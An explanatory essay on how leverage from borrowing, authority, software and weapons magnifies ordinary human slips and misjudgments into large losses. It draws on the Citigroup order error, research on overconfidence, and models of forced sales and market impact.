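# How leverage turns ordinary human decision errors into large-scale disasters

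## What is leverage, and what is claimed about it?

In the broad sense, leverage is the amount of money, force, labour or machinery that one person's decision sets in motion, relative to what that person could do or pay for alone. In finance, the word refers more narrowly to positions larger than the owner's own money could buy. The broad sense matters for the study of accidents because two people with different leverage can make the same mistake and do very different amounts of harm.

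Suppose a shopper wants to spend £60 on coffee but types 60 into the box for the number of bags. At £6 a bag, the bill comes to £360, and the shopper either notices at the checkout or sends most of the coffee back. On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London trading arm made the same mistake. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a UK regulator, later fined the firm and gave the following figures in its *Final Notice* (2024). The trader wanted to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million but typed the value into the field for the number of units, creating an order for $444 billion. The bank's software blocked more than half of it and passed the rest to an algorithm, which began selling across Europe. The trader cancelled the order after 14 minutes. By then the firm had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and the episode cost it $48 million.

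Typing a value into the wrong box takes no more carelessness at a bank than at home. The psychologist James Reason argues in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, a chapter of his book *The Human Contribution*, that the consequences of an error depend more on circumstances than on psychology. Someone who switches on the kettle instead of the toaster feels silly, while an operator who moves the wrong control in a nuclear plant may help to cause a catastrophe. Reason thinks managers, journalists and lawyers are prone to a "false symmetry", the assumption that a terrible result must have been caused by a monumental blunder. He also writes that the operator's slip at Chernobyl in 1986 was a necessary part of the disaster but would not have caused the explosion by itself.

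### Four forms of leverage

Borrowed money is the most familiar form of leverage, and the only one with an agreed unit of measurement. A person with £10,000 who borrows £90,000 controls £100,000.

Authority over people is a form of leverage that requires no borrowing. A manager with 500 staff can commit 500 days' work with one instruction, and if that instruction rests on an unchecked assumption, so does all the work. Authority often extends to other people's money as well. The Citigroup trader had borrowed nothing personally; the bank's own resources backed the desk's trades. Unlike with other forms of leverage, the people who receive an order can notice that it makes no sense and object.

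Once written, a program can repeat an action a thousand times within moments and with almost no extra effort, so a wrong instruction can spread further before anyone checks it. The FCA warned of this when it said that, without proper controls, the speed and complexity of markets can turn "otherwise manageable errors into significant events".

Weapons multiply the harm a person can do in anger or by mistake. Someone who could injure only a few people with bare hands can destroy a city if they have the power to order a missile launch, and correcting the error afterward would not undo the destruction.

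These forms combine, as authority and software did in the Citigroup case. One can count the staff under a manager or the repetitions of a program, but there is no common unit for comparing 500 employees with a tenfold loan. Any statement that one person has "more leverage" than another is therefore a rough judgment when their leverage takes different forms.

### Borrowing, futures and options

The financial cases need some vocabulary, and a small balance sheet supplies most of it. A fund has 10 of its own capital (in millions, say) and borrows 90. It puts all 100 into shares. Own capital is whatever would remain for the owners if the fund sold everything and repaid its lenders. Financial leverage is the value of the position divided by that capital, here 100 / 10 = 10. If we ignore interest, changes in the share price do the following:

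| Change in share price | Position | Debt | Own capital | Financial leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 90 | 10 | 10 |
| Up 5% | 105 | 90 | 15 | 7 |
| Down 5% | 95 | 90 | 5 | 19 |
| Down 10% | 90 | 90 | 0 | No capital left |
| Down 15% | 85 | 90 | −5 | Lenders are 5 short |

A 5% fall takes half the capital and raises leverage from 10 to 19, without anyone having decided to take more risk. To get back to 10, the fund would have to sell 45 of its remaining 95 and repay 45 of debt, just after the price had dropped. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, describes in *Leverage in Nonbank Financial Intermediation* (2025) how demands for cash force sales, the sales depress prices, and the lower prices bring new demands on everyone who holds the same assets.

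A fund can reach the same position without a loan by using derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on another asset. The simplest is the futures contract. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US regulator of these markets, defines it in *Futures Market Basics* as an agreement to buy or sell a commodity at a future date, with the price and amount fixed at the start. Most traders close their contracts before the delivery date, so they never deliver or receive the commodity. Futures on a share index work similarly, with a cash payment instead of delivery.

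A trader who enters a futures contract puts down margin, a deposit against possible losses. *Margin*, by the exchange operator CME Group, says the deposit is not a down payment, because the trader does not own the underlying goods. It also says that margin is typically 3 to 12% of the contract's notional value, which is the full value of the assets the contract refers to. A trader who holds only the deposit therefore has leverage of roughly 8 to 33. CME Group's *The Power of Leverage* gives the example of a share-index contract with a notional value of $103,800 and a margin of $5,060, which makes the leverage about 20. A fall of just under 5% in the index would use up the whole deposit.

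Long before that, the trader would get a margin call, a demand for more money. Brokers revalue accounts every trading day and issue the call when an account falls below a set minimum, the maintenance margin. If the initial margin is $8,000, the maintenance margin is $6,500, and losses have reduced the account to $4,200, the trader must add $3,800 at once to restore the full $8,000. The CFTC warns that customers can pay more than they first invested. The trader's supervisor can also learn from a margin call that a position has lost money.

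Notional value overstates what a trader is likely to lose, because the loss is the notional value times the percentage change in price. Citigroup lost $48 million, about 3% of the value of the shares it sold by mistake. Notional value overstates the danger even more when the trader holds a hedge, a second position that gains when the first one loses. A farmer with wheat in the ground can sell wheat futures now, and if the price drops, the profit on the futures makes up for the lower income from the harvest. The CFTC counts most participants in futures markets as hedgers, and the FSB lists hedging as one way leverage can reduce risk. A hedge protects the trader only if both positions are real, because either one alone is a bet on the full notional value.

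The buyer and seller of an option face very different risks. A call option gives its buyer the right to buy shares at a fixed price, the strike price, up to a certain date; a put option gives the right to sell. The buyer pays the seller a nonrefundable premium up front. *An Introduction to Options*, an investor guide from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), gives the example of a call on 100 shares with a strike price of $70 and a premium of $2.20 a share, or $220 in total. If the shares are at $65 on the last day, the buyer lets the option lapse and loses the $220 premium, which is the most the buyer can lose.

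The seller in that case keeps the $220. But if the shares stand at $80, a seller who does not already own them must buy at $80 and hand them over at $70, which costs $1,000 and leaves a net loss of $780. At $120 the net loss is $4,780, and the possible loss has no upper limit. Selling options therefore brings in cash immediately, usually in modest amounts, in exchange for a possible large loss later. For months it can be hard to tell a careful seller from a reckless one from their profits.

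### Slips, mistakes and broken rules

An ordinary error is one that competent, well-meaning people make routinely. People dispute whether the famous disasters contain ordinary errors, and Reason's classification of errors by intention makes the dispute easier to follow. If the action did not go as planned, it was a slip (the person did the wrong thing) or a lapse (the person forgot something). If the action went as planned but the plan was bad, it was a mistake. In Reason's medical examples, a doctor who writes 5 milligrams instead of 0.5 has made a slip, and a nurse who gives a dose late has had a lapse. A doctor who uses the wrong formula to adjust a dose has made a mistake, as has a junior doctor who does not know that kidney patients need an adjustment.

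Violations are a separate category. Reason describes them in *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour*, the next chapter of the same book, as departures from rules that are usually deliberate but not meant to cause harm, which separates them from sabotage. People break rules to save time, to show off, or because they cannot do the job otherwise. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), uses much the same scheme, and cautions that some failures will not fit a single category.

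In *Human factors in financial trading*, Meghan Leaver and Tom Reader (2016) apply these ideas to trading. They class the "fat finger" error, such as an extra zero in a price, as a slip. They also write that trading incidents typically come from problems across an organisation and seldom from rogue traders, meaning employees who make unapproved trades. That may well be right for everyday incidents, but their 750 cases provide little evidence about the rare enormous losses. The cases came from a voluntary reporting system at one energy trading firm, and a trader who is hiding a position has a strong reason not to report it.

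Critics focus on those cases. If a trader lied to the bank for months, they argue, the lesson is about dishonesty, not ordinary error. Reason partly answers this with an example from the railways. British Rail forbade its shunters to stand between wagons while an engine was pushing them together. But on some wagons the coupling would reach only while the buffers were compressed, so men stood there anyway, and some died each year. Reason argues that breaking the rule need not hurt anybody, and that the deaths come from errors people make while breaking it.

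In finance, this would mean that breaking a position limit or hiding a loss enlarges the stake or disables a safeguard, and that an ordinary misjudgment then loses the money. This is a reasonable way to analyze such a case, but it does not settle the argument, because the critic can reply that the enlargement was the disaster and that honest people with the same poor judgment would have lost a tolerable sum. The analysis of each case has to establish how much of the damage came from the misjudgment and how much from the concealment.

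### The claim

The claim is that ordinary errors can cause very large accidents because leverage increases the damage they do. If so, accidents will get larger as single decisions control more, even if people don't get worse at deciding. Leverage can also do a great deal of good, because it increases the benefits of sound decisions too.

Expected damage depends on how often people err, what share of their errors get past the checks, and how much harm each of those errors does. A thousandfold increase in means that raised harm in proportion would leave expected damage unchanged if the people in charge erred a tenth as often and their checks let through a hundredth of the previous share of errors. The claim therefore needs three premises, one about each factor, and any of them could be false.

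1. Error rates fall little as a person's means grow. There are reasons to expect this. The HSE says that training cannot eliminate slips and lapses, which happen in familiar tasks that people perform without much thought, and Reason goes as far as saying that the best people can make the worst errors, partly because they often supervise others, juggle several tasks and get distracted. These are explanations, however, and the premise needs measurements. Leaver and Reader's estimate that about 1% of trades lead to an incident shows that professionals err, without showing whether they err less than people with smaller sums in hand. Evidence that selection, experience or sheer caution cuts errors roughly in proportion to the stakes would refute the premise.

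2. Damage grows at least in step with means. For a small investment this is close to arithmetic, since twice the shares lose twice the money in the same fall. Outside finance, and for very large positions within it, it is an empirical matter. Harm might level off, for instance because an exchange halts trading or because there is only so much for a faulty program to spoil. The premise would fail if losses from comparable errors regularly grew more slowly than the means behind them.

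3. Safeguards do not automatically keep pace. The Citigroup order gives ammunition to both sides. The Prudential Regulation Authority, a second UK regulator, found in the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) that the London desk had no limit on the total value of a basket that a trader could not override, although the firm's equivalent desk in New York had one, and that the PRA had repeatedly criticised the firm's trading controls before the incident. Yet by the FCA's figures other automatic controls blocked or suspended about $418 billion of the $444 billion. One morning at one bank cannot decide the matter. The premise would be wrong if organisations generally strengthened their checks as the stakes rose, enough to offset the larger harm from each error that gets through, and did so before an accident or a regulator forced them to.

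## Do people who command more make fewer mistakes?

There is good reason to expect people who command more to make fewer mistakes, because employers try to promote people with sound records, those people get years of practice, and anyone about to move a billion dollars has reason to check the decision. But a modest improvement would not offset a thousandfold increase in the resources they control. A direct test would track the same people's error rates as their resources grew. The available evidence is less direct, and most of it concerns overconfidence, which researchers can measure without knowing what the best decision would have been.

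### Three kinds of overconfidence

*The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) distinguishes three kinds of overconfidence. A student who thinks she got five quiz questions right when she got three has overestimated her score. If she believes she came top of the class when half the class beat her, she has overplaced herself. Overprecision is being too sure that an estimate is right, whether the estimate is high or low.

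Overestimation and overplacement depend on how hard the task is. After a hard quiz, people tend to overestimate their scores but think they did worse than others, and after an easy one they do the reverse. Moore and Healy argue that people know their own performance imperfectly and other people's even less well, so their guesses stay close to what they expected beforehand. Someone who expected 5 out of 10, and scored 9 on a quiz that everyone found easy, might guess 8 for herself and 7 for the rest. Overprecision is more consistent. Its size varies with how the question is asked, but Moore and Healy found that changing the question does not turn it into excessive doubt. That makes it the best of the three for comparing people in very different jobs.

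To measure how well people judge their own accuracy, researchers ask for a range instead of a single number. For an 80% range, the forecaster thinks the truth has a 1-in-10 chance of falling below the bottom and a 1-in-10 chance of exceeding the top. People are well calibrated if their stated confidence matches their hit rate, so over a hundred unrelated questions, about 80 of these ranges should contain the truth. A single miss doesn't prove that a forecaster is poorly calibrated, because even a perfectly calibrated one would miss one time in five. People who know little about a subject can still be well calibrated if they give very wide ranges. In the laboratory studies that Moore and Healy review, ranges that people called 90% certain contained the right answer less than half the time.

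### Finance chiefs and security officials

In *Managerial Miscalibration* (2013), Ben-David, Graham and Harvey asked senior finance executives at US companies every quarter from 2001 to 2011 to forecast the next year's return on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies' shares. The executives also gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the actual return. The return fell inside that range in 36% of 13,346 forecasts.

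The thousands of forecasts behind that figure test only 40 overlapping outcomes, because everyone who answered in the same quarter was forecasting the same number, and the decade included the crash of 2008. Even in a calm stretch from 2003 to 2006, however, the hit rate was only 59%. The ranges were also narrow compared with a longer record of returns. They averaged 14.5 percentage points wide, while the middle 80% of actual one-year returns since 1950 spanned 42.2 points. Only 5 to 8% of the people invited usually replied, though Ben-David and colleagues found no sign that overprecise forecasters were more likely to reply.

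They describe the result as consistent with earlier experiments, whose subjects were mostly students. Within the sample, finance chiefs at larger firms did slightly better, with a hit rate of 38.0% at firms with sales above $500 million and 34.2% at smaller ones. That difference is what we would expect if selection favored better judges, but even the higher rate is less than half the 80% target. Experience also helps a little. According to *The Persistence of Miscalibration*, a follow-up study, finance chiefs widen their ranges after a miss, but their strong conviction limits how much they learn from it.

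Ben-David and colleagues also found that firms with more overprecise finance chiefs tended to invest more and carry more debt, though they could not show that the overprecision was the cause. If the pattern is real, an average error rate understates the problem, because the people who most underestimate the risk tend to manage more of the borrowed money.

The closest thing to a like-for-like comparison comes from the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman, who surveyed 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners for *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025). Most were taking courses that officers normally complete on reaching the rank of colonel. Each official estimated the chances that 30 to 40 statements were true, such as that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. When officials gave a statement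 a 90% chance, it was true 57% of the time. When they said they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

Friedman scored each answer by squaring the difference between the stated probability and the truth, with 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. An answer of 90% gets a penalty of 0.01 if the statement is true and 0.81 if it is false, while an answer of 50% always gets 0.25. The officials averaged 0.280, so they would have done better by answering 50% to everything. They rated true statements as likelier than false ones, but their excess certainty cancelled out the benefit of that knowledge. Friedman also gave one of the surveys to 775 members of the public, who were about as overconfident as the officials. He says in Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials* (2025) that he has found similar biases in undergraduates,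 master's students and financial professionals.

Critics can fairly object that people answer a survey quickly and would take more care over a war. Friedman accepts that his data measure intuition. He also cites studies of real intelligence work, in which Canadian government analysts were underconfident in 1,514 forecasts and two smaller sets of American judgments gave mixed results. This is the strongest evidence here against a fixed rate of overconfidence. It is hard to tell whether the Canadian analysts had better judgment or whether colleagues and editors toned their drafts down. If the editing made the difference, an official who acts without that safeguard would not benefit.

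### Investors, traders and chief executives

Misjudging a probability in a survey costs nothing, so it helps to look at people with money at risk. In *Trading Is Hazardous to Your Wealth*, Barber and Odean (2000) examined the accounts of 66,465 American households from 1991 to 1996. The market returned 17.9% a year and the average household earned 16.4%, but the households that traded most earned 11.4%. Before trading costs, frequent and infrequent traders earned nearly the same returns, so the gap between them came mostly from those costs. Overconfidence would be a good explanation for so much trading, although account records cannot rule out that some people simply enjoy it.

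*Do Professional Traders Exhibit Myopic Loss Aversion?* (Haigh and List, 2002) compared 54 people from the trading floor of the Chicago Board of Trade with 64 students. In each of nine rounds, players could bet up to 100 units on a lottery with a 1/3 chance of winning two and a half times the stake and a 2/3 chance of losing the stake. The average gain was 2.5/3 − 2/3, or about 17% of the stake.

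Suppose a player feels losses 1.4 times as strongly as gains. A single round looks bad, because 1.4 × 2/3 is more than 2.5/3. Three rounds taken together look good, because wins often cover the losses, and the player would refuse only if losses felt more than about 1.56 times as strong as gains. Economists call this myopic loss aversion. It leads people to turn down bets that they would accept if they checked their results less often.

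Haigh and List expected professional traders to be largely free of myopic loss aversion, but the traders showed it more strongly than the students. The traders bet about 45 units when they saw each result and 75 when they decided and saw results three rounds at a time, while the students' bets rose from 51 to 62.5. The traders' group included brokers, clerks and exchange staff, but Haigh and List found no difference between them. The traders' payoffs were four times the students', to make the money worth their attention. *Myopic Loss Aversion* describes another field experiment that also found the bias in professional traders. Experience does seem to help with some other biases. Haigh and List cite earlier work by List in which market experience reduced or removed them in decisions that involved no risk.

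Evidence on chief executives comes from how long they keep their stock options, an indirect measure of overconfidence. Companies pay executives partly in these options, which usually last ten years and can be used after about four. An executive whose job and savings both depend on one company has good reason to cash in early and invest the money elsewhere. Malmendier and Tate (2007), in *Who Makes Acquisitions?*, therefore classed executives as overconfident if they kept options into the final year even though the shares stood at least 40% above the strike price. In a sample of 394 large US firms from 1980 to 1994, the odds of making an acquisition were 65% higher under these executives. Investors also reacted worse to their deals. The buyer's shares lost an average of 0.90% in the three days around an announcement, against 0.12% for other chief executives. For a company worth $10 billion,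 those are losses of $90 million and $12 million.

Executives may hold an option for innocent reasons, such as delaying tax or obeying a company rule. Kaplan, Sorensen and Zakolyukina (2020), in *What Is CEO Overconfidence?*, checked the measure against long interviews with 67 people who later ran public companies. The late holders scored lower on listening, openness to criticism and analytical skill, which fits overconfidence, but there were only nine of them.

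Malmendier and Tate compare chief executives with one another, so their figures do not show whether chief executives as a group are more overconfident than the public. The figures are still relevant to whether promotion filters out overconfident people. Their later review, *Behavioral CEOs* (2015), cites evidence that overconfident senior executives are more likely to get the top job. One proposed explanation, which Ben-David and colleagues also mention, is that overconfident managers take big risks and are either promoted or fired, while cautious managers end up in the middle. Boards may even want overconfident chief executives, since the review also links overconfidence to more successful innovation. Holding power may also affect judgment. In experiments, Nathanael Fast and colleagues (2012) found that making people feel powerful made them more overconfident in their own knowledge.

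### Chasing a loss

Overconfidence leads people into bad positions, and loss chasing keeps them there. Loss chasing means raising the stake after a loss in the hope of getting back to even. *Prospect Theory* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1979) offers the standard explanation, proposing that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and not by their total wealth. Given a hypothetical choice between a certain gain of 3,000 and an 80% chance of gaining 4,000, 80% of respondents took the certain gain. When the same sums were losses, 92% preferred the gamble, although its average loss was larger, at 3,200.

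A hypothetical trader who is down $100,000 shows how this leads to chasing losses. She can close the position or take a bet with even odds of recovering everything or ending up $225,000 down. The bet leaves her $112,500 down on average, so closing is better. But according to the theory, each further dollar of loss hurts less than the one before. Suppose her pain is the square root of the loss in thousands of dollars, and ignore the theory's adjustment for how people perceive probabilities. The pain of closing is then 10, the square root of 100. The pain of the bet is either 0 or 15, which averages 7.5, so she takes the bet.

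If she could accept the loss and count from today, the same bet would offer a gain of $100,000 or a further loss of $125,000. She would turn it down, because the gain would bring 10 units of pleasure and the loss at least 11 units of pain, or roughly double that if, as Kahneman and Tversky argue, losses weigh more heavily than equal gains.

Professional traders chase losses with real money. In *Do Behavioral Biases Affect Prices?* (2005), Joshua Coval and Tyler Shumway found that traders at the Chicago Board of Trade who lost money in the morning regularly took above-average risks in the afternoon. Someone gambling with their own cash soon has to stop, but a trader such as Nick Leeson at Barings could keep chasing losses with the bank's money.

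### How often people slip

Slips are less a matter of judgment, and engineers estimate how often they happen using human reliability analysis, a field that developed largely around nuclear power. In their 1983 handbook for the US nuclear regulator, Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann estimated that an operator following a long written procedure has about a 3 in 1,000 chance of skipping a given step when ticking steps off, and 1 in 100 when not. Jeremy Williams's HEART method (1986) gives an error rate of about 1 in 2,500 for a completely familiar, well-designed task that a motivated expert performs often, 1 in 50 for routine work done fast, and about 1 in 6 for complex work that demands real understanding. Williams multiplies these rates by up to 11 when time is short and by up to 3 when the operator is inexperienced. Both sets of figures combine measurements with expert judgment, so they are accurate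 to within a factor of ten at best.

At an error rate of 1 in 2,500, a trading desk that enters 500 orders a day would make a slip about once a week. Inexperience triples the error rate, while the rate for Williams's complex task is about 400 times the rate for his familiar one. Well-resourced organisations can therefore cut slips a great deal, but mainly by simplifying the task and giving people time, and much less by finding better people.

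### When practice does improve judgment

Weather forecasters are the usual counterexample to pessimism about expert judgment. Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler (1977) found that when forecasters in Chicago gave a probability of rain, it rained about as often as they said. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein (2009), who had long been on opposite sides of the debate about expert intuition, agreed on two conditions for trusting it. The situation must contain regular patterns that a person could learn, and the person must have had long practice with quick, clear feedback. Forecasters find out the next day whether it rained, and they get this feedback several hundred times a year.

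Selection and training can also help outside meteorology. The Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of people to forecast world events, identified a group of highly accurate "superforecasters", and Friedman reports that an hour of online training improved its other forecasters. In his own survey, a random group of officials spent two minutes reading about their predecessors' overconfidence. Their average score improved from 0.291 to 0.274, almost entirely because they became more cautious. They still scored worse than if they had answered 50% every time, and a single survey cannot show whether the caution lasted.

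The premise that error rates fall little as people command more resources holds up fairly well for overprecision, and less well for tasks that people can practise and simplify. But the decisions that commit the most resources often fail Kahneman and Klein's conditions for developing skilled judgment. A chief executive may make only a few large acquisitions in a career, learn years later how each turned out, and never find out what would have happened without it. A reckless seller of options can mistake months of steady income for proof of skill, so practice may only increase the seller's confidence.

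## How fast does the damage grow as leverage rises?

If people who command more err nearly as often as everyone else, their losses depend on how many errors the checks catch and how much each of the others costs. A short formula puts these together:

expected yearly loss = n × p × (1 − c) × D(L)

Here n is the number of decisions in a year and p is the chance that a given decision is wrong. The catch rate, c, is the share of errors stopped before they do harm. D(L) is the average damage from an uncaught error when the decision-maker has leverage L.

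Suppose the trading desk makes about one slip a week, or 50 a year, and its checks catch 98% of them, so one gets through each year and costs $10,000. If every order becomes ten times as large and damage grows in proportion, the expected loss rises to $100,000 a year. To bring it back to $10,000, the desk would have to catch 99.8% of its slips, so that one got through every ten years. If orders were a thousand times their original size, it would have to catch 99.998%.

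Some of that improvement may require no extra effort, because huge errors can be easier to spot. A mistyped order for $444 billion looks odder than one for $4 million. But people with a lot of authority can often override the checks, and then c falls as L rises.

### How small a fall wipes out a borrower

For an investor who borrows, the damage follows from the balance sheet. Someone with leverage L earns the asset return r on the whole position and pays the interest rate i on the borrowed part:

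return on own capital = L × r − (L − 1) × i

At leverage 3, with loans at 4% interest, a 7% rise in the assets returns 13% on the investor's equity, and a 7% fall loses 29%. If we ignore interest, a fall of 1/L wipes out the investor's equity at leverage L. That is a 50% fall at leverage 2 and a 4% fall at leverage 25, roughly the leverage of the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management before its near-collapse in 1998.

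Falls of 4% are common. Shares whose yearly returns have a standard deviation of 20% lose 4% or more in over a fifth of all months. An investor who owns the same shares without borrowing loses everything only if they become worthless. Leverage therefore makes ruin much more likely, as well as making each loss bigger.

Interest adds to the damage at high leverage. At 25 to 1 and an interest rate of 5%, the yearly interest is 120% of the investor's own capital. The assets have to rise by 0.8% over the year for the investor to avoid ruin, and by 4.8% to break even.

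### Forced sales

This arithmetic assumes the investor doesn't trade while prices move, but lenders rarely allow that. Suppose a fund holds 100 units of shares, its lender won't let its leverage rise above the starting level, and every 10 units it sells push the price down by a further 1%. If the price falls by 2%, the fund has to sell. Each forced sale lowers the price and leads to another, smaller sale, until the selling stops.

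| | Leverage 5 | Leverage 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Own capital at the start | 20 | 10 |
| Loss from the 2% fall alone | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| First forced sale | 8 | 18 |
| All forced sales | 12 | 46 |
| Total loss | 3.1 | 5.1 |
| Share of own capital lost | 15.5% | 51% |

Doubling the leverage more than triples the share of capital lost when there are forced sales, whereas without them the share would only have doubled, from 10% to 20%. This damage is convex, meaning that it more than doubles when the size of the action doubles.

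In real markets, sellers also cause losses for others. *Suffocating Fire Sales* (Detering, Meyer-Brandis and colleagues, 2021) analyses a model in which each institution sells a share of its holdings that depends on how much of its capital it has lost. The resulting price drop can force sales even at institutions that the original shock did not affect. Whether a small shock fades or ends in disaster depends on how much capital the institutions have and how far their holdings overlap. The paper gives the hedge fund Archegos Capital as a recent example. When shares in the media company ViacomCBS fell in March 2021, Archegos had to sell off its leveraged bets on them, which made the fall worse.

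The size of the original error may matter less than one would think. *How big is too big?* (Tessone, Garas and colleagues, 2012) modelled a network in which any member that fails passes its load on to its neighbours. Changing the size of a large outside shock by 10 to 50% made little difference to how far the failures spread. The safety margins and the shape of the network mattered much more. Similarly, in the example above, halving the price fall from 2% to 1% at leverage 10 reduces the fund's loss from 51% to 35% of its capital, while halving the leverage and keeping the 2% fall reduces it to 15.5%.

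These are models, and the evidence from actual crashes is harder to interpret. Donier and Bouchaud (2015), in *Why Do Markets Crash?*, cite studies in which news could not explain large price jumps, which suggests feedback of this kind. Using Bitcoin data, they found that crashes depend on liquidity, roughly how much people can trade without moving the price. If that holds in other markets, a forced sale of the same size does more harm when trading is light.

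### How overconfidence sets the leverage

The discussion so far has taken leverage as given, but investors choose it using the same estimates of risk and return that people tend to get wrong.

Someone who gains 50% one year and loses 50% the next has an average return of zero and only 75% of the original money. Big swings eat into compound growth, and leverage makes the swings bigger. For an investor who keeps leverage constant, a standard approximation is:

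excess growth = L × m − L² × s² / 2

Growth here means the yearly growth of the investor's money beyond what a safe deposit would earn. The asset's excess return, m, is its average return above the safe interest rate, and s is its volatility. The gain rises in proportion to leverage, L, while the drag from volatility rises with L², so growth peaks at L = m/s² and then falls. Choosing this level of leverage is known as the Kelly criterion, after John Kelly, who published the idea in 1956.

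Suppose m is really 4% and s is 20%. The best leverage is then 0.04/0.04 = 1, which means no borrowing at all. Two investors each get one number wrong by a factor of two:

| Belief | Leverage chosen | Growth the investor expects | Growth the investor gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both numbers right | 1 | 2% | 2% |
| Excess return is 8% | 2 | 8% | 0% |
| Volatility is 10% | 4 | 8% | −16% |

An investor who is too optimistic about the return loses the growth. Underestimating volatility through overconfidence does far more damage, because the choice of leverage depends on the square of volatility. After five years at −16% a year, the investor would typically have about 45% of what a safe deposit would have paid.

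This is why overprecision is such an expensive kind of overconfidence for people who can borrow. Ben-David and colleagues surveyed finance chiefs, who gave ranges for returns about a third as wide as the historical spread. An investor who underestimated volatility by that much would choose more than eight times the best leverage. The finance chiefs were answering a survey, so this is not an estimate of what they would do with real money.

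Borrowing too little does much less damage than borrowing too much. At half the best leverage, the investor still gets three-quarters of the best growth (1.5% instead of 2%), while at double the best leverage there is no growth at all. Investors who are unsure of their estimates therefore have good reason to borrow less than the amount the formula gives. The formula also understates the risk of heavy borrowing, because it assumes that prices move smoothly and that investors can adjust their positions at no cost. At leverage 4, a sudden 25% drop wipes out the investor's entire stake before they can adjust.

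Someone who chooses high leverage may have judged the odds correctly. At leverage 4, the average wealth of a large group of investors would still outgrow a safe deposit by 16% a year, because a lucky few would become enormously rich while the typical investor lost money. A trader who gets a share of the profits and never pays back a loss might choose that gamble even with accurate estimates.

An average error rate can understate the damage when misjudgment drives leverage. Suppose half of all managers get 1% of their decisions wrong, the other half get 3% wrong, and damage is proportional to leverage. If everyone has leverage of 10, expected damage per decision is 0.02 × 10 = 0.20 units. If the careful half have leverage of 5 and the careless half 15, it is 0.25 units, a quarter higher, even though the average error rate and average leverage are the same.

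### One large decision-maker or a thousand small ones

If a thousand people manage $1 million each, and each has a 1% chance every year of making an error that loses all of it, then on average ten of them err and lose a total of $10 million a year. If one person manages the whole $1 billion instead, with the same 1% chance of losing it all, the average loss is still $10 million a year.

The single manager's yearly losses vary much more than the combined losses of the thousand managers. Their standard deviation is about $100 million, compared with about $3 million for the thousand managers, a ratio of about 32 (the square root of 1,000). The thousand managers lose between $4 million and $16 million in nearly every year. The single manager has a 90% chance of getting through a decade without losing anything, so an outsider can learn very little from a good record. The thousand managers make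 about a hundred errors in a decade, which other people can learn from.

If damage is proportional to the size of the loss, a society that could spread the cost over centuries would have no reason to prefer a hundred losses of $10 million to one loss of $1 billion. It does have a reason if the single loss does more harm than the hundred smaller ones combined, for example by bankrupting the people who depended on the money.

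The comparison also assumes that the small managers err independently, but they may not, because people read the same news, buy the same software and copy each other. A correlation of just 0.1 between any two managers' losses would raise the group's standard deviation to about $32 million, so the single manager's would be only three times as large. Diversifying can also make institutions' portfolios more alike, and Detering and colleagues found that forced sales then spread further unless the institutions have plenty of capital. Splitting one large decision-maker into many small ones therefore helps much less if their errors are correlated.

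### Why a tenfold position costs 32 times as much to sell

The strongest measurements of convex damage come from market impact, the price movement that a trader's own buying or selling causes. *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?* (Sato and Kanazawa, 2024) uses eight years of records from every trading account on the Tokyo Stock Exchange. Because traders usually split a large order into many small ones, Sato and Kanazawa treated consecutive orders in the same direction from the same account as one large order, then measured how far the price moved.

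They found that the move grew with the size of the order raised to a power, and that the power averaged 0.489 across 2,299 sets of stock data. A power of one half is a square root, and after a correction for a small statistical bias the average was 0.500. It also came out close to one half when they looked at 1,293 active traders separately. In symbols:

price move = k × daily volatility × √(order size / daily trading volume)

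The constant k averaged about 0.84 in Tokyo. At that value, if a share has a daily volatility of 2% and a trading volume of $1 billion a day, selling $10 million of it moves the price by about 0.17%, and selling $100 million moves it by about 0.53%. The larger sale moves the price only about three times as far, but the move affects ten times as many of the seller's shares. If the price follows the square-root curve during the sale, the cost is two-thirds of the final move times the amount sold. That is about $11,000 for the small sale and $355,000 for the large one, or about 32 times as much.

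In general, the cost of a sale grows with the order size to the power 1.5. Sato and Kanazawa measured price moves, and the cost is the price move multiplied by the order size. If the price moves with the square root of the order size, a tenfold sale costs about 32 times as much. If the price moved in direct proportion to the order size, the same sale would cost a hundred times as much, so the square root is the milder assumption.

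Other data show the same pattern. *The "double" square-root law* (2025) describes it as one of the most robust regularities found in markets in the last 30 years. Vasaikar (2026), in *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact*, tested it on 178 days of trading in Apple shares and found that a square-root curve fitted the data better than a straight line or a logarithm. That study covers one company, and Vasaikar had to reconstruct the large orders from anonymous records.

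But the law describes ordinary trading, and a fund that has to sell several days' worth of volume in a falling market is well outside the conditions in which people have tested it. The fund's cost could be higher, given what Donier and Bouchaud found about liquidity, or lower if bargain hunters step in.

### Stones, pebbles and rogue traders

The writer and former options trader Nassim Taleb uses convex damage as a general argument against size. In *On the Difference Between a Large Stone and a Thousand Pebbles*, a chapter of *Antifragile* (2012), he retells an old story about a king who has sworn to crush his son with a great stone. An adviser has the stone broken into pebbles, so that the king can keep his oath by throwing them without doing much harm. Taleb also gives the example of driving a car into a wall once at 50 miles an hour, which is far worse than doing so ten times at 5. The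 energy of a moving car grows with the square of its speed, so the single crash involves ten times as much energy as the ten slow ones combined.

Taleb thinks that for anything fragile and still unbroken, harm must grow faster than the size of the shock. A coffee cup gets countless small knocks, and it would have broken long ago if each did as much harm, relative to its size, as a fall to the floor. This argument works for cups but is less convincing for things that recover, because a person heals between bruises and a bank can earn back a small loss. They could survive many small blows even if the harm from each were proportional to its size.

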